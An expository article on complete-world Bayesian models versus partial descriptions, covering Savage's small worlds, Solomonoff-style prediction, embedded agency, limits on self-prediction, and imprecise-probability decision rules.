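# Partial world descriptions and complete-world Bayesian models in theories of rational agents

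## What is the difference between a complete and a partial description of the world?

In logic and decision theory, a complete world is a description that settles every fact relevant to an agent. A partial description settles some facts and leaves the rest open, so it fits many complete worlds. In the standard theory of rational agents, a Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to complete worlds, updates them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best average result. Logicians, philosophers and statisticians have also built theories in which an agent's models may leave questions open. Much of the recent interest in these theories comes from people who study agents that are part of the world they describe.

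### Complete worlds in logic and in decision theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the idea of a possible world with the example of Anne, who is working at her desk. She is directly aware of a small situation, which consists of her computer, some music, and her husband's voice in the next room. That situation is part of a larger one, the house, which is part of the neighbourhood, and so on. It seems reasonable to think that this series has a limit, a situation that includes all the others, and this limit is the actual world. Other possible worlds are other ways the whole could have been. Logicians use possible worlds to define "necessarily" (true in every possible world) and "possibly" (true in at least one).

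A complete description of a world makes every sentence either true or false, because at any given world a sentence is false exactly when it is not true. The philosopher Robert Adams built this requirement into his 1974 definition of a world, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Possible Worlds*. He defined a world as a consistent set of propositions that is also maximal, meaning that for every proposition $p$, the set contains either $p$ or its negation. A consistent set is a partial description if, for some $p$, it neither contains nor implies $p$ or its negation.

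Decision theory asks for less. The American statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out the best-known theory of rational choice under uncertainty, defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The word "relevant" matters a good deal. If a cook wonders which of a dozen eggs are rotten, a state is a list of twelve verdicts, and there are $2^{12} = 4096$ of them. The cook can ignore the weight of the eggs. An event is a set of states ("exactly one egg is rotten" contains twelve), and an act is a function that attaches an outcome to each state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* writes Savage's rule, the expected utility of an act $f$ is

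$$U(f)=\sum_i u(f(s_i))\cdot P(s_i),$$

where $P(s_i)$ is the agent's probability for state $s_i$ and $u$ measures how much the agent values an outcome. Take a stroll that may or may not meet with rain. Suppose a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a wet one 0, and any walk with an umbrella 6. If rain has probability 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home scores 7 and taking it scores 6. Above a probability of 0.4 the umbrella wins.

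Savage knew that nobody reasons with states that describe the whole history of the universe. Taken literally, his theory requires a person to choose one plan for an entire life in view of every possible state, and he admitted that people cannot do this even for a picnic or a game of chess. So he let the agent work in a "small world", formed by ignoring some of the distinctions in the "grand world". If only the brown egg in a dozen matters, then "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state of the one-egg world. In the dozen-egg world, the same sentence covers $2^{11} = 2048$ states. Whether a description is complete therefore depends on the question, and a Bayesian can fairly say that small worlds already let an agent ignore most of the universe.

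An outcome that looks fixed in a small world can still be uncertain in the grand world. How good it is to win a car, for example, depends on whether the winner falls ill or gets to take a long holiday. Savage therefore treated each small-world outcome as an act in the grand world, with its own uncertain results. This uncertainty can distort the probabilities inferred from an agent's bets. Suppose a convertible is worth 3 if the summer is sunny and 1 if it is rainy, and the two are equally likely. A ticket that wins the car only if the summer is sunny is worth 1.5, and one that wins it only if the summer is rainy is worth 0.5. An observer who treated the car as a fixed prize would conclude from the agent's bets that the agent gives sun a probability of 3/4. Savage thought people would rarely be misled like this, but he could find no practical test to rule it out, and he took that as a reason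 for caution.

### How a standard Bayesian agent works

The cleanest setting is the prediction of a sequence of bits, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, lays out step by step. The agent sees one bit at a time, each a 0 or a 1. A complete world is a whole infinite sequence. A hypothesis, meaning one candidate account of the environment, is a probability measure $\mu$ over such sequences. It gives a number to every finite beginning $x$, starting from 1 for the empty sequence, and it obeys

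$$\mu(x0)+\mu(x1)=\mu(x).$$

Before it observes anything, the agent gives each hypothesis $\mu_i$ a positive weight $w_i$. These weights are its prior. The agent's probability for a beginning $x$ is the weighted sum $\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$, and its probability that the next bit is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. After each bit, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

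An agent that both predicts and acts needs a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible history of observations. Its hypotheses give probabilities for observations in response to its actions, and it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. Savage already treated a sequence of decisions as a single choice of policy.

### A sequence with free bits

Suppose a sequence begins 00 11 11 00 11, with every second bit repeating the one before it and the other bits following no known rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that "any child" will quickly learn the pattern. The practical problem they had in mind was a program that learns to read characters from a stream of images, each followed by its label. A fairly simple rule may determine the label from the image even if no rule governs which images arrive.

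Of the 64 possible strings of six bits, 8 fit the repetition rule. The rule is a partial description because it excludes the other 56 strings but does not specify how probability is divided among the remaining 8. A complete hypothesis must also specify that division. The equation for $\mu$ requires the probabilities of 0 and 1 to sum to one after any history to which $\mu$ gives positive probability, so $\mu$ cannot leave the probability of the next bit unspecified.

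The obvious choice is to treat the free bits as independent, each with probability one half of being a one. This is a strong claim, even though it seems to assume nothing. It implies, for instance, that the number of ones among the first thousand free bits will lie between 450 and 550 with probability above 99 percent.

When the agent updates, it then scores the hypothesis on that claim along with everything else. Suppose an agent starts with two equally weighted hypotheses. Under the copying hypothesis, the free bits are fair coin tosses and every second bit repeats the one before. Under the rival, there is no copying, and each bit is independently a 1 with probability 0.9. Suppose the first hundred pairs are ninety 11s and ten 00s. The copying hypothesis gave each pair probability 0.5, while the rival gave 0.81 to each 11 and 0.01 to each 00. Over all hundred pairs, the evidence favors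 the rival by about 74 to 1, although the repetition rule held in every pair. If the next free bit is a 0, the agent will give a probability of about 84 percent to a 1 following it.

A Bayesian will answer, correctly, that this prior was too poor, and that a copying hypothesis with the right frequency of ones would have beaten both. But the free bits follow no known rule, so the agent cannot be sure that any hypothesis on its list describes them, and it takes theorems to establish how far a rich enough prior makes up for this. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, instead makes the copying rule itself a hypothesis. Her incomplete model is a convex set of probability measures (any mixture of two members is also a member), and here it contains every measure under which the second bit of each pair repeats the first. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*,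 applies the same idea to strategies that predict every second bit and give no useful predictions for the others.

### Being uncertain and having no opinion

An agent that assigns probability one half to each value of a free bit is uncertain which complete world is actual, while an agent that assigns no probabilities to those values has no opinion about the bit. These two states of mind can lead to different choices.

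One ticket pays a dollar if the next free bit is 1, and another pays a dollar if it is 0. An agent that gives each outcome probability one half is indifferent between the tickets. Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a bonus to one option, since an indifferent person will then choose that option however small the bonus is. This agent would therefore choose the first ticket if it came with an extra cent. An agent with no opinion about the bit may be unable to rank the tickets, even with the extra cent.

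Savage's theory excludes the second agent. His first axiom requires a complete ordering of acts, so for any two acts the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Together with his other axioms, this yields a unique probability for every event, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He mentioned the temptation to let some pairs of acts go unranked, but he kept the axiom. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight, and Kosoy describes an incomplete model as a hybrid of Knightian and probabilistic uncertainty. With such a model, expected utility no longer determines what the agent should do. The agent can still be offered the tickets, so a theory that permits "no opinion" needs another rule for choosing.

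### Four ways to leave things open

The most direct way to represent a partial description is to hold many distributions instead of one. In the example, the seventh bit is free, so for every probability from 0 to 1, the agent's set would contain a distribution that assigns that probability to the bit being 1. Under every distribution in the set, the eighth bit would repeat the seventh. This idea usually takes the form of a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions that represents one state of belief.

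An agent can also assign exact probabilities directly to events or sentences, such as "bit 8 equals bit 7", without a list of complete worlds from which to add them up. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory assigns probabilities to propositions in this way. It rests on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that the propositions in this theorem form an atomless algebra, which means that every non-contradictory proposition can be split into more specific ones, so none is a complete world. The agent leaves the finest detail open but still has a probability for every proposition it considers.

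Logicians can instead let a sentence lack a truth value. In a partial model, "bit 7 is 1" may be neither true nor false, which logicians call a truth-value gap. Whether "bit 8 equals bit 7" can still be true in that case depends on which set of rules we use for compound sentences.

Situation semantics, finally, starts with a limited part of the world, as the example of Anne at her desk did, but does not extend it to a complete world. A situation is a part of the world that settles some matters and not others. In the example, it might contain the device that copies each free bit but not the source that produces the bits. Nothing in the situation needs to be vague or uncertain, since the source lies outside it.

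### When the truth is missing from the agent's list

Sterkenburg shows that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one if the true environment is among its hypotheses with non-zero weight. A learning problem that meets this condition is called realizable, and game theorists say that the agent's prior has a "grain of truth".

Without realizability, an agent may keep making the same mistake. For example, an agent might believe it is watching a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, when the tosses really come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, sixteen heads, and so on. If it starts by assuming that all biases are equally likely, it gives heads a probability of 2/3 after the sixteen heads, but the next thirty-two tosses are all tails. At the end of each later run, it again gives a probability of about 2/3 to the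 side that just came up, and the other side then comes up for twice as many tosses.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that a Bayesian predictor never does much worse than the best hypothesis on its list, even if none of the hypotheses is true. If the best hypothesis began with weight $w$, the predictor's total logarithmic score falls short of that hypothesis's by at most $\log(1/w)$, however long the sequence runs. This guarantee is of little use when every hypothesis on the list is bad, and it covers only predictions. The optimality results they survey for the actions of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised Bayesian agent, all assume realizability.

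That assumption is hardest to defend for an embedded agent, one that is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible version of the game in his head, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside her environment, so a full description of it would include her and whatever she uses to store the description. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) makes the point in computational terms by arguing that the environment's own dynamics simulate the agent, so the environment necessarily has greater capacity than any agent within it. The presence of other agents is also a problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that if AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI,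 that environment falls outside the class of hypotheses the first one considers.

Self-reference is one of three tests that show what complete and partial descriptions can each do for an agent in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who must draw the final route of an unfinished road. The construction crew looks at the map and deliberately builds a different route, so any definite map is false. An agent whose beliefs are part of the world can face statements whose truth similarly depends on what it believes, and a theory should specify what the agent may believe about them.

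Another test is whether an agent can represent an opponent who can predict its moves, and whether it then plays well. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, such an opponent's play depends on the agent's policy and not just on the moves already made.

The last case is the embedded decision. An agent that cares only about money and is offered either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill should take the ten. But its choice is part of the world, so each complete world contains exactly one of the two acts. If the agent knows itself well enough to predict that it will take the ten, it still needs a way to work out what it would get by taking the five.

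## Why might an agent inside the world be unable to model all of it?

It seems obvious that an agent cannot hold a full model of a world that includes the agent, but people give different reasons for this. Kosoy gave two in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. The first is that an agent that hears a prediction of its own behaviour may do the opposite. The second is that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so it takes more computation to run than any one of them and is too big to be one of them. Kosoy offered these as two views of one paradox, but a bigger computer would help only with the second. Logicians and physicists have added a third kind of argument, about which beliefs and answers can exist together in one world.

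### The cost of running every hypothesis

The obvious way for a Bayesian forecaster to compute its weighted sum of predictions is to run every hypothesis. Suppose it has three, which take 10, 20 and 50 steps to produce a prediction. The forecaster then needs at least 80 steps. If a fourth hypothesis took as many steps as the whole forecaster, say $C$, then $C$ would have to be at least $80+C$, which is impossible. Kosoy argues in her paper on incomplete models that, in general, a forecaster's computational complexity always exceeds that of every hypothesis in its class. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls this problem irreflexivity. An exact simulation of a world that contains the agent has to reproduce whatever the agent computes, so it requires too much computation to be one of the agent's own hypotheses.

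In the interview with Filan, Kosoy concluded that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". All of their hypotheses take little computation to run, so the agents assign probability one to the world having this property. Evidence cannot change this, because updating only redistributes probability among the hypotheses they already have.

A short program can generate a very intricate world, even if running it takes a lot of computation. A short predictor can also learn to predict sequences far more complex than itself. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* gives the example of a trivial predictor that can learn any sequence ending in an unbroken run of zeros, however complex the part before the zeros. So knowing that an agent is smaller than its world tells us little by itself about whether the agent can model all of it.

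A program can contain its own full source code, by a standard result about computation called Kleene's recursion theorem. Self-description is therefore not the obstacle, even though a full model of the world might seem to need a model of the agent, which would contain another model of the world, and so on forever. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states the theorem this way. For any total computable function $f$ that turns programs into programs, there is a program $e$ that computes the same thing as $f(e)$. If $f(x)$ is a program that prints the text of $x$, then $e$ prints its own text. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) explains that a program can also use its text as data in a longer computation.

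In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, the physicist David Wolpert (2024) considers a deterministic, computable universe made up of a computer and its environment. Let $g(t,w,n)$ be the state of the whole universe at time $t$ if the environment starts in state $w$ and the computer starts with program $n$. By the recursion theorem, for any $t$ there is a program $n^*$ that outputs $g(t,w,n^*)$ for every $w$. Running $n^*$, the computer therefore calculates the state of the whole universe at time $t$, including its own state. There is no infinite regress, because the run finishes after $t$ and the computer only has to report a state it has already passed through. Wolpert compares the intuition that this is impossible to an old argument that no machine could copy itself without destroying itself, which the mathematician John von Neumann refuted by designing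 a machine that could.

This does not solve the embedded agent's problem. Someone has to give the computer the complete initial state of its environment, its memory has to be able to grow without limit, and the answer about time $t$ arrives after $t$ has passed. The agent can know its own program and still be unable to predict the program's behavior early enough for the prediction to be useful.

A commenter on Gelb's post objected to the argument about computational demands, saying that learning need not involve simulating anything. In the commenter's example, an unknown rule assigns a number to every graph (a set of nodes, some of them joined by links). Under one hypothesis, the number is the size of the largest group of nodes in which every two share a link. Under the other, it is the size of the largest group in which no two do. Both numbers are so hard to compute in general that an efficient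 learner cannot hope to run either hypothesis. Yet the learner can tell the hypotheses apart with one query about a graph of $n$ nodes in which every possible link is present, since the answer is $n$ under the first and 1 under the second. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class of hypotheses and not on how complex each one is.

Kosoy replied under the same post that this is true but "mostly immaterial". Outside contrived examples, she argued, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. She found it extremely implausible that anyone could find a class that people can write down in practice, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the real universe. This judgement about plausibility is weaker than the original claim that such a hypothesis is impossible. I think it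 is still right, and the graph example helps show why. Even after the learner has identified the rule, it lacks the computing resources to work out the number for the next large graph, so it cannot use the rule to predict that number.

### An environment that does the opposite

Suppose a program $p$ looks at the bits so far and names the next one. Then let the environment run $p$ and produce the other bit:

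$$x_t = 1 - p(x_1 \dots x_{t-1}).$$

The predictor is wrong every time. The sequence is computable, and generating it takes hardly more computation than running $p$. Logicians call this kind of construction diagonalisation.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) adapts the construction to predictors that give probabilities. At each step, the environment estimates the predictor's probability for a 1, with an error of at most 1/8. It outputs a 1 if the estimate is at most 1/2, and a 0 otherwise, so the predictor never gives more than 5/8 to the bit that appears. If a Bayesian mixture gives this sequence a positive weight $w$, then the predictor's expected logarithmic score over $H$ bits, calculated under the mixture, is lower than the mixture's own by at least $wH\log_2(8/5)-1$ bits. With a weight of 0.01 and ten thousand bits, this lower bound is about 67 bits, and it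 grows without limit as $H$ increases.

A sequence that defeats one predictor can still be learned by another. Every computable sequence has some predictor that learns it, as *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* also proves, but no computable predictor learns all of them. If we add the sequence an agent fails to predict to its list, we get a new agent that fails on a different sequence. Even the universal predictor, which no computer can run, fails on some sequence. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes how to construct that sequence and notes that a stronger predictor, with access to a suitable oracle, could predict it perfectly.

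*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* notes that the argument does not rule out guarantees over a fixed number of steps or for a restricted class of environments. The argument also applies only if the environment knows or computes what the agent predicts, which opponents and markets may do but the weather does not.

A forecast can be correct even when the environment reacts to it. Suppose that when a traffic forecaster announces that a fraction $p$ of drivers will take the bridge, a fraction $0.9-0.5p$ take it. A forecast of 0.6 then comes true. The contradiction arises only if the reaction jumps, like the switch from 1 to 0 above, and reflective oracles avoid it by randomising at the jump.

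### Questions a device cannot answer reliably

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derived limits that do not depend on computing power at all. Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe that its laws allow, so that each $u$ in $U$ is a complete world. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup $X(u)$ records how someone configured the device, including the question they asked. The conclusion $Y(u)$ is the device's answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ that makes the device answer "is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?" correctly in every history with that setup:

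$$X(u)=x \;\Rightarrow\; \bigl(Y(u)=1 \iff \Gamma(u)=\gamma\bigr).$$

No device can infer its own conclusion. If $\Gamma$ is $Y$ and $\gamma$ is −1, the device would have to answer yes exactly when its answer is no, which is impossible.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, argues against Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of an intellect that knows every force and position and can therefore see the whole future. In a clockwork universe, the laws of physics carry all the possible states in which the intellect is thinking "yes" at eleven o'clock forward to a set of states at noon. At ten, someone asks the intellect whether the universe at noon will be outside this set, and its answer is what it is thinking at eleven. If it is thinking "yes", the universe will be inside the set. If it is thinking "no", the universe will be outside. The intellect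 is wrong either way, even if someone puts the correct answer into its program beforehand.

Two devices also cannot both infer each other's conclusions if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose Bob is set up to answer "is Alice's answer yes?" and Alice is set up to answer "is Bob's answer no?". If both were right, Bob's answer would be both the same as Alice's and the opposite of it, which is impossible.

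These theorems apply broadly, since Wolpert counts a device as successful even if it gets the right answer by accident. But they are weaker evidence against complete worlds than they may seem. For any single quantity, some device can infer it, and Wolpert grants that the limits often do not matter, because people rarely need one device to infer everything. More importantly, every history in $U$ specifies what the device answers and whether the answer is right. A Bayesian can assign probabilities to all of these histories and be uncertain about its own next answer. But it cannot have a method that reliably answers every question about which history it is in.

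### Beliefs that no single model can contain

Brandenburger and Keisler (2006), in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, ask whether one model can contain every belief that two players might have about each other. In their models, Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states, and in each state a player considers some of the other's states possible. Ann believes a statement about Bob if it holds in all the states of his that she considers possible. She *assumes* it if those are exactly the states in which it holds, which makes it her strongest belief. The following configuration turns out to be impossible:

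> Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

For the formal proof, let $D$ be the set of Ann's states $x$ such that Bob rules out $x$ in every state of his that she considers possible in $x$. Suppose that in some state $x$ Ann believes that Bob assumes $D$. Then, in every state of his that she considers possible, the states of hers that he considers possible are exactly the members of $D$. If $x$ is in $D$, he must consider $x$ possible, but by the definition of $D$ he rules it out. If $x$ is not in $D$, then in at least one of those states he considers $x$ possible, and since he considers only members of $D$ possible, $x$ is in $D$, which is a contradiction.

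Brandenburger and Keisler use this to prove that every such model has a hole, which is a statement in ordinary first-order logic that is true of one player in some state but that the other player never assumes. In every model, at least one of six fairly simple statements marks a hole, including "Ann believes that Bob rules out nothing". Each pair of states in the model completely describes what the players think about each other, so anyone who lists such descriptions can also formulate a belief that the list leaves out. The problem can arise even without a sentence that refers directly to itself. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) builds a version modeled on Yablo's paradox, an infinite list of sentences each of which denies all the later ones.

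The result is narrower than "no model can contain all beliefs". Brandenburger and Keisler construct models in which a player can *believe* every possible statement, so the paradox depends on the stronger notion of assumption. It also depends on both players, since a model can easily let Ann assume everything about Bob if it does not have to do the same for him. Brandenburger and Keisler also find complete models for languages that have "and", "or", "all" and "some" but lack "not". Game theorists still use complete models. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) describe a standard approach that assumes a structure containing all possible beliefs, which is consistent with the result because such structures restrict what counts as a possible belief.

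### What happens when the truth is missing

None of this would matter much if an agent with a slightly wrong list of hypotheses made only slightly wrong predictions. Sometimes that is what happens. Gelb sets the earlier example of coin tosses in doubling runs beside a sequence in which heads and tails strictly alternate. The agent again believes in a fixed but unknown bias. After $h$ heads in $N$ tosses, it follows Laplace's rule of succession and gives heads a probability of

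$$\frac{h+1}{N+2}.$$

The estimate settles at 1/2 on the alternating sequence. The agent misses the pattern, but 1/2 is the best approximation its hypotheses allow, and it matches the long-run frequency.

On the doubling runs, the agent never settles. The table shows its position at the end of several runs and how long it keeps favouring the wrong side in the next run.

| Tosses so far | Run just ended | Probability that the same side comes up again | Next run | Tosses in the next run on which the agent favours the wrong side |
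|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 heads | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails | 3 |
| 15 | 8 tails | 11/17 ≈ 0.65 | 16 heads | 5 |
| 31 | 16 heads | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails | 11 |
| 63 | 32 tails | 43/65 ≈ 0.66 | 64 heads | 21 |

More data does not help. The agent favours the wrong side for about a third of every run, and because the runs keep doubling in length, each period of error lasts about twice as long as the one before.

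The agent predicts the next toss slightly better on the doubling runs than on strict alternation, with an average logarithmic loss of about 0.92 bits per toss compared with about 1 bit. But its longer forecasts are much worse on the doubling runs. After 2,047 tosses of the doubling sequence, when a run of heads has just ended, the agent expects about 667 heads in the next thousand tosses, give or take 18 or so, and gets none. At the same point in the alternating sequence, it expects about 500 and gets exactly 500. Kosoy says more generally that when the true environment may lie outside the class, the available guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts, whereas a Bayesian agent that has learned a true hypothesis can rely on it arbitrarily far ahead.

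## How do sets of probability distributions leave questions open?

An agent that doubts every hypothesis on its list can hold many probability distributions at once, without weighing them against each other, instead of settling for the least bad hypothesis. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this idea in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), and the statistician Peter Walley built a full theory of inference on it in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). Both were mainly concerned with sparse evidence, not with agents too small to model their worlds completely. Levi held that on some evidence "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary", even for someone who thinks about it with complete clarity (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

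### One state of belief, many distributions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains the idea with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. The urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A Bayesian drawing a marble needs a single probability for blue. An agent with a credal set can instead hold one distribution for every probability of blue from 0 to 2/3. In each distribution, red has probability 1/3 and yellow has the remainder.

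| Event | Lowest probability in the set | Highest probability in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Yellow | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or blue | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The constraint on red fixes two rows of the table and leaves an interval in each of the others. For a quantity $f$, such as the payoff of a bet, the lower and upper expectations over a credal set $\mathcal{M}$ are

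$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in\mathcal{M}}E_p(f),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{M}}E_p(f).$$

The intervals leave out some of what the agent believes. A ticket that pays a dollar on blue has a lower expectation of zero, and so does a ticket that pays a dollar on yellow. But the two tickets together have an expectation of exactly 2/3 of a dollar under every distribution in the set, because the probabilities of blue and yellow always add up to 2/3. Each distribution is still over complete worlds, which here are the three colours the marble might have, so the agent leaves open how likely each world is but not the answer to any question within a world.

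Exact probabilities can produce intervals too. Suppose rain tomorrow has probability 0.7 and a train strike has probability 0.6, and the agent knows nothing about how the two are related. The probability of both then lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Treating the two events as independent gives 0.42, but independence is a substantial claim, as it was for the free bits in the copying sequence.

Levi required credal sets to be convex, which means that a set containing two distributions also contains every weighted average of them. He argued that each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict between the two distributions, so an agent that suspends judgement should not rule any of them out. But two events can be independent under both distributions and not under their average. Suppose two independent events each have probability 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under the other. Under the even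 average, each event has probability 1/2, but the probability that both occur is 5/18 rather than the 1/4 that independence would require.

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. An agent that compares lower expectations has both preferences, since the lower expectation is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". But a Bayesian can explain them too. The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet often has an advantage, and a model with precise probabilities can represent that suspicion. Ellsberg's choices are therefore only weak evidence that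 people hold imprecise beliefs.

### Beliefs as buying and selling prices

Walley tied these intervals to what an agent would pay. The *lower prevision* of a gamble is the price below which the agent would buy it, and the *upper prevision* is the price above which the agent would sell it. In the urn example, an agent would pay nothing for a dollar ticket on blue and would sell one only for about 67 cents or more. At 30 cents, it would neither buy nor sell. Bruno de Finetti, who founded the betting approach to probability, assumed that an agent unwilling to buy at some price must be willing to sell at it. Walley dropped this assumption, which makes the two prices equal.

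The prices still have to fit together. An agent *avoids sure loss* if it would never pay more for a collection of gambles than the collection could possibly return. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, states the failure of this condition as

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \underline{P}(f_i)>\sup\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^n f_i\Bigr],$$

where $\underline{P}(f_i)$ is the agent's lower prevision for gamble $f_i$. For example, an agent that pays 60 cents for a dollar ticket on one horse and 60 cents for a dollar ticket on the rest of the field has spent \$1.20 on a certain dollar.

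*Coherence* is a stricter requirement than avoiding a sure loss. Suppose an agent would pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, up to 20 cents for the same ticket on the second horse, and only up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if either wins. No combination of bets at these prices guarantees the agent a loss. But it would pay 50 cents for the two separate tickets, which together have the same payoff as the combined ticket, so its price for the combined ticket is too low to fit its other prices. Walley's *natural extension* raises that price to 50 cents, the highest that the agent's other prices imply.

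The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains a theorem that buying prices are coherent if and only if they are the lower expectations of some set of probability distributions, or credal set. The best-known defence of precise probabilities is the Dutch book argument, which says that a bookmaker can take a sure profit from anyone whose prices break the laws of probability. This argument yields a single distribution only if the agent must have a single price for each gamble. Without that requirement, the same reasoning yields a credal set, although several sets can give the same prices.

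### Three rules that disagree

An agent could still pick one distribution from its set and maximise expected utility, but the best option can depend on which distribution it picks. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. One option is best if that probability is below 0.4, a second is best between 0.4 and 2/3, and a third is best above 2/3. The agent knows nothing that favours one of these ranges over the others.

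In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three decision rules that use the whole set of distributions. Their example is a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.25 and 0.75. *Maximin* picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Levi's *E-admissibility* permits an option if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. *Maximality*, which Walley seems to favour, permits an option unless some single alternative beats it under every distribution. If the set contains only one distribution, all three rules reduce to maximizing expected utility.

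| Option | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| Take a fixed sum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Maximin, maximality |

Maximin chooses the fixed sum because its value of 0.4 exceeds the bets' worst-case expected value of 0.25. E-admissibility rejects only the fixed sum, since at least one of the two bets is worth 0.5 or more under every distribution in the set. Maximality permits all three options. It allows the fixed sum because neither bet is better under every distribution, since the bet on heads is worse if heads has probability 0.3 and the bet on tails is worse if heads has probability 0.7.

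If the agent tosses a separate fair coin to decide which bet to take, its expectation is 0.5 under every distribution in the set, so all three rules now reject the fixed sum. Troffaes uses such mixtures to argue for E-admissibility over maximality, because no mixture of other options can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. Schervish and colleagues show that the two rules coincide whenever the agent may mix its options freely and its credal set is closed. Mixing creates a new problem for maximin, because once the separate coin has picked the bet on heads, that bet's lower expectation is only 0.25 and the agent would rather have the fixed sum.

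Schervish and colleagues prove that none of the three rules exposes an agent to a sure loss from bets it strictly prefers to not betting. If a collection of bets loses money in every state, it has a negative expectation under any given distribution in the set, so at least one of the bets must have a negative expectation under that distribution. No agent following any of the three rules would strictly prefer that bet to not betting.

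Troffaes notes that under E-admissibility and maximality, as an agent's beliefs become more definite and its credal set shrinks, it may lose permissible options but never gains any. Maximin, by contrast, usually selects one option even if the agent knows nothing. This helps an agent that has to act, but its choice then comes from caution more than from knowledge.

### When learning widens the interval

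The usual way to update a credal set is to condition every distribution in it on the evidence. This can make an agent's beliefs less definite. Let $X$ be the event that a fair coin lands heads, and let $Y$ be an event independent of the toss about which the agent knows nothing, so that its probability $y$ could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone checks both and tells the agent whether they agree, meaning that both happened or neither did. For each $y$,

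$$P(X\mid \text{agreement})=\frac{\tfrac12 y}{\tfrac12 y+\tfrac12(1-y)}=y.$$

When the agent hears that $X$ and $Y$ agree, its probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. If it hears instead that they disagree, its probability for heads is $1-y$, which covers the same interval. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*.

The philosopher Roger White objected that learning whether a fair coin's outcome agrees with a completely unknown event $Y$ seems to have no bearing on how the coin landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is true only if $y$, the probability of $Y$, is exactly 1/2. If $Y$ is very likely, agreement is good evidence of heads, and if $Y$ is very unlikely, it is good evidence of tails. An agent with a credal set is like a group of Bayesians with different values of $y$, who all start at 1/2 for heads and then reach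 different probabilities without any of them making a mistake.

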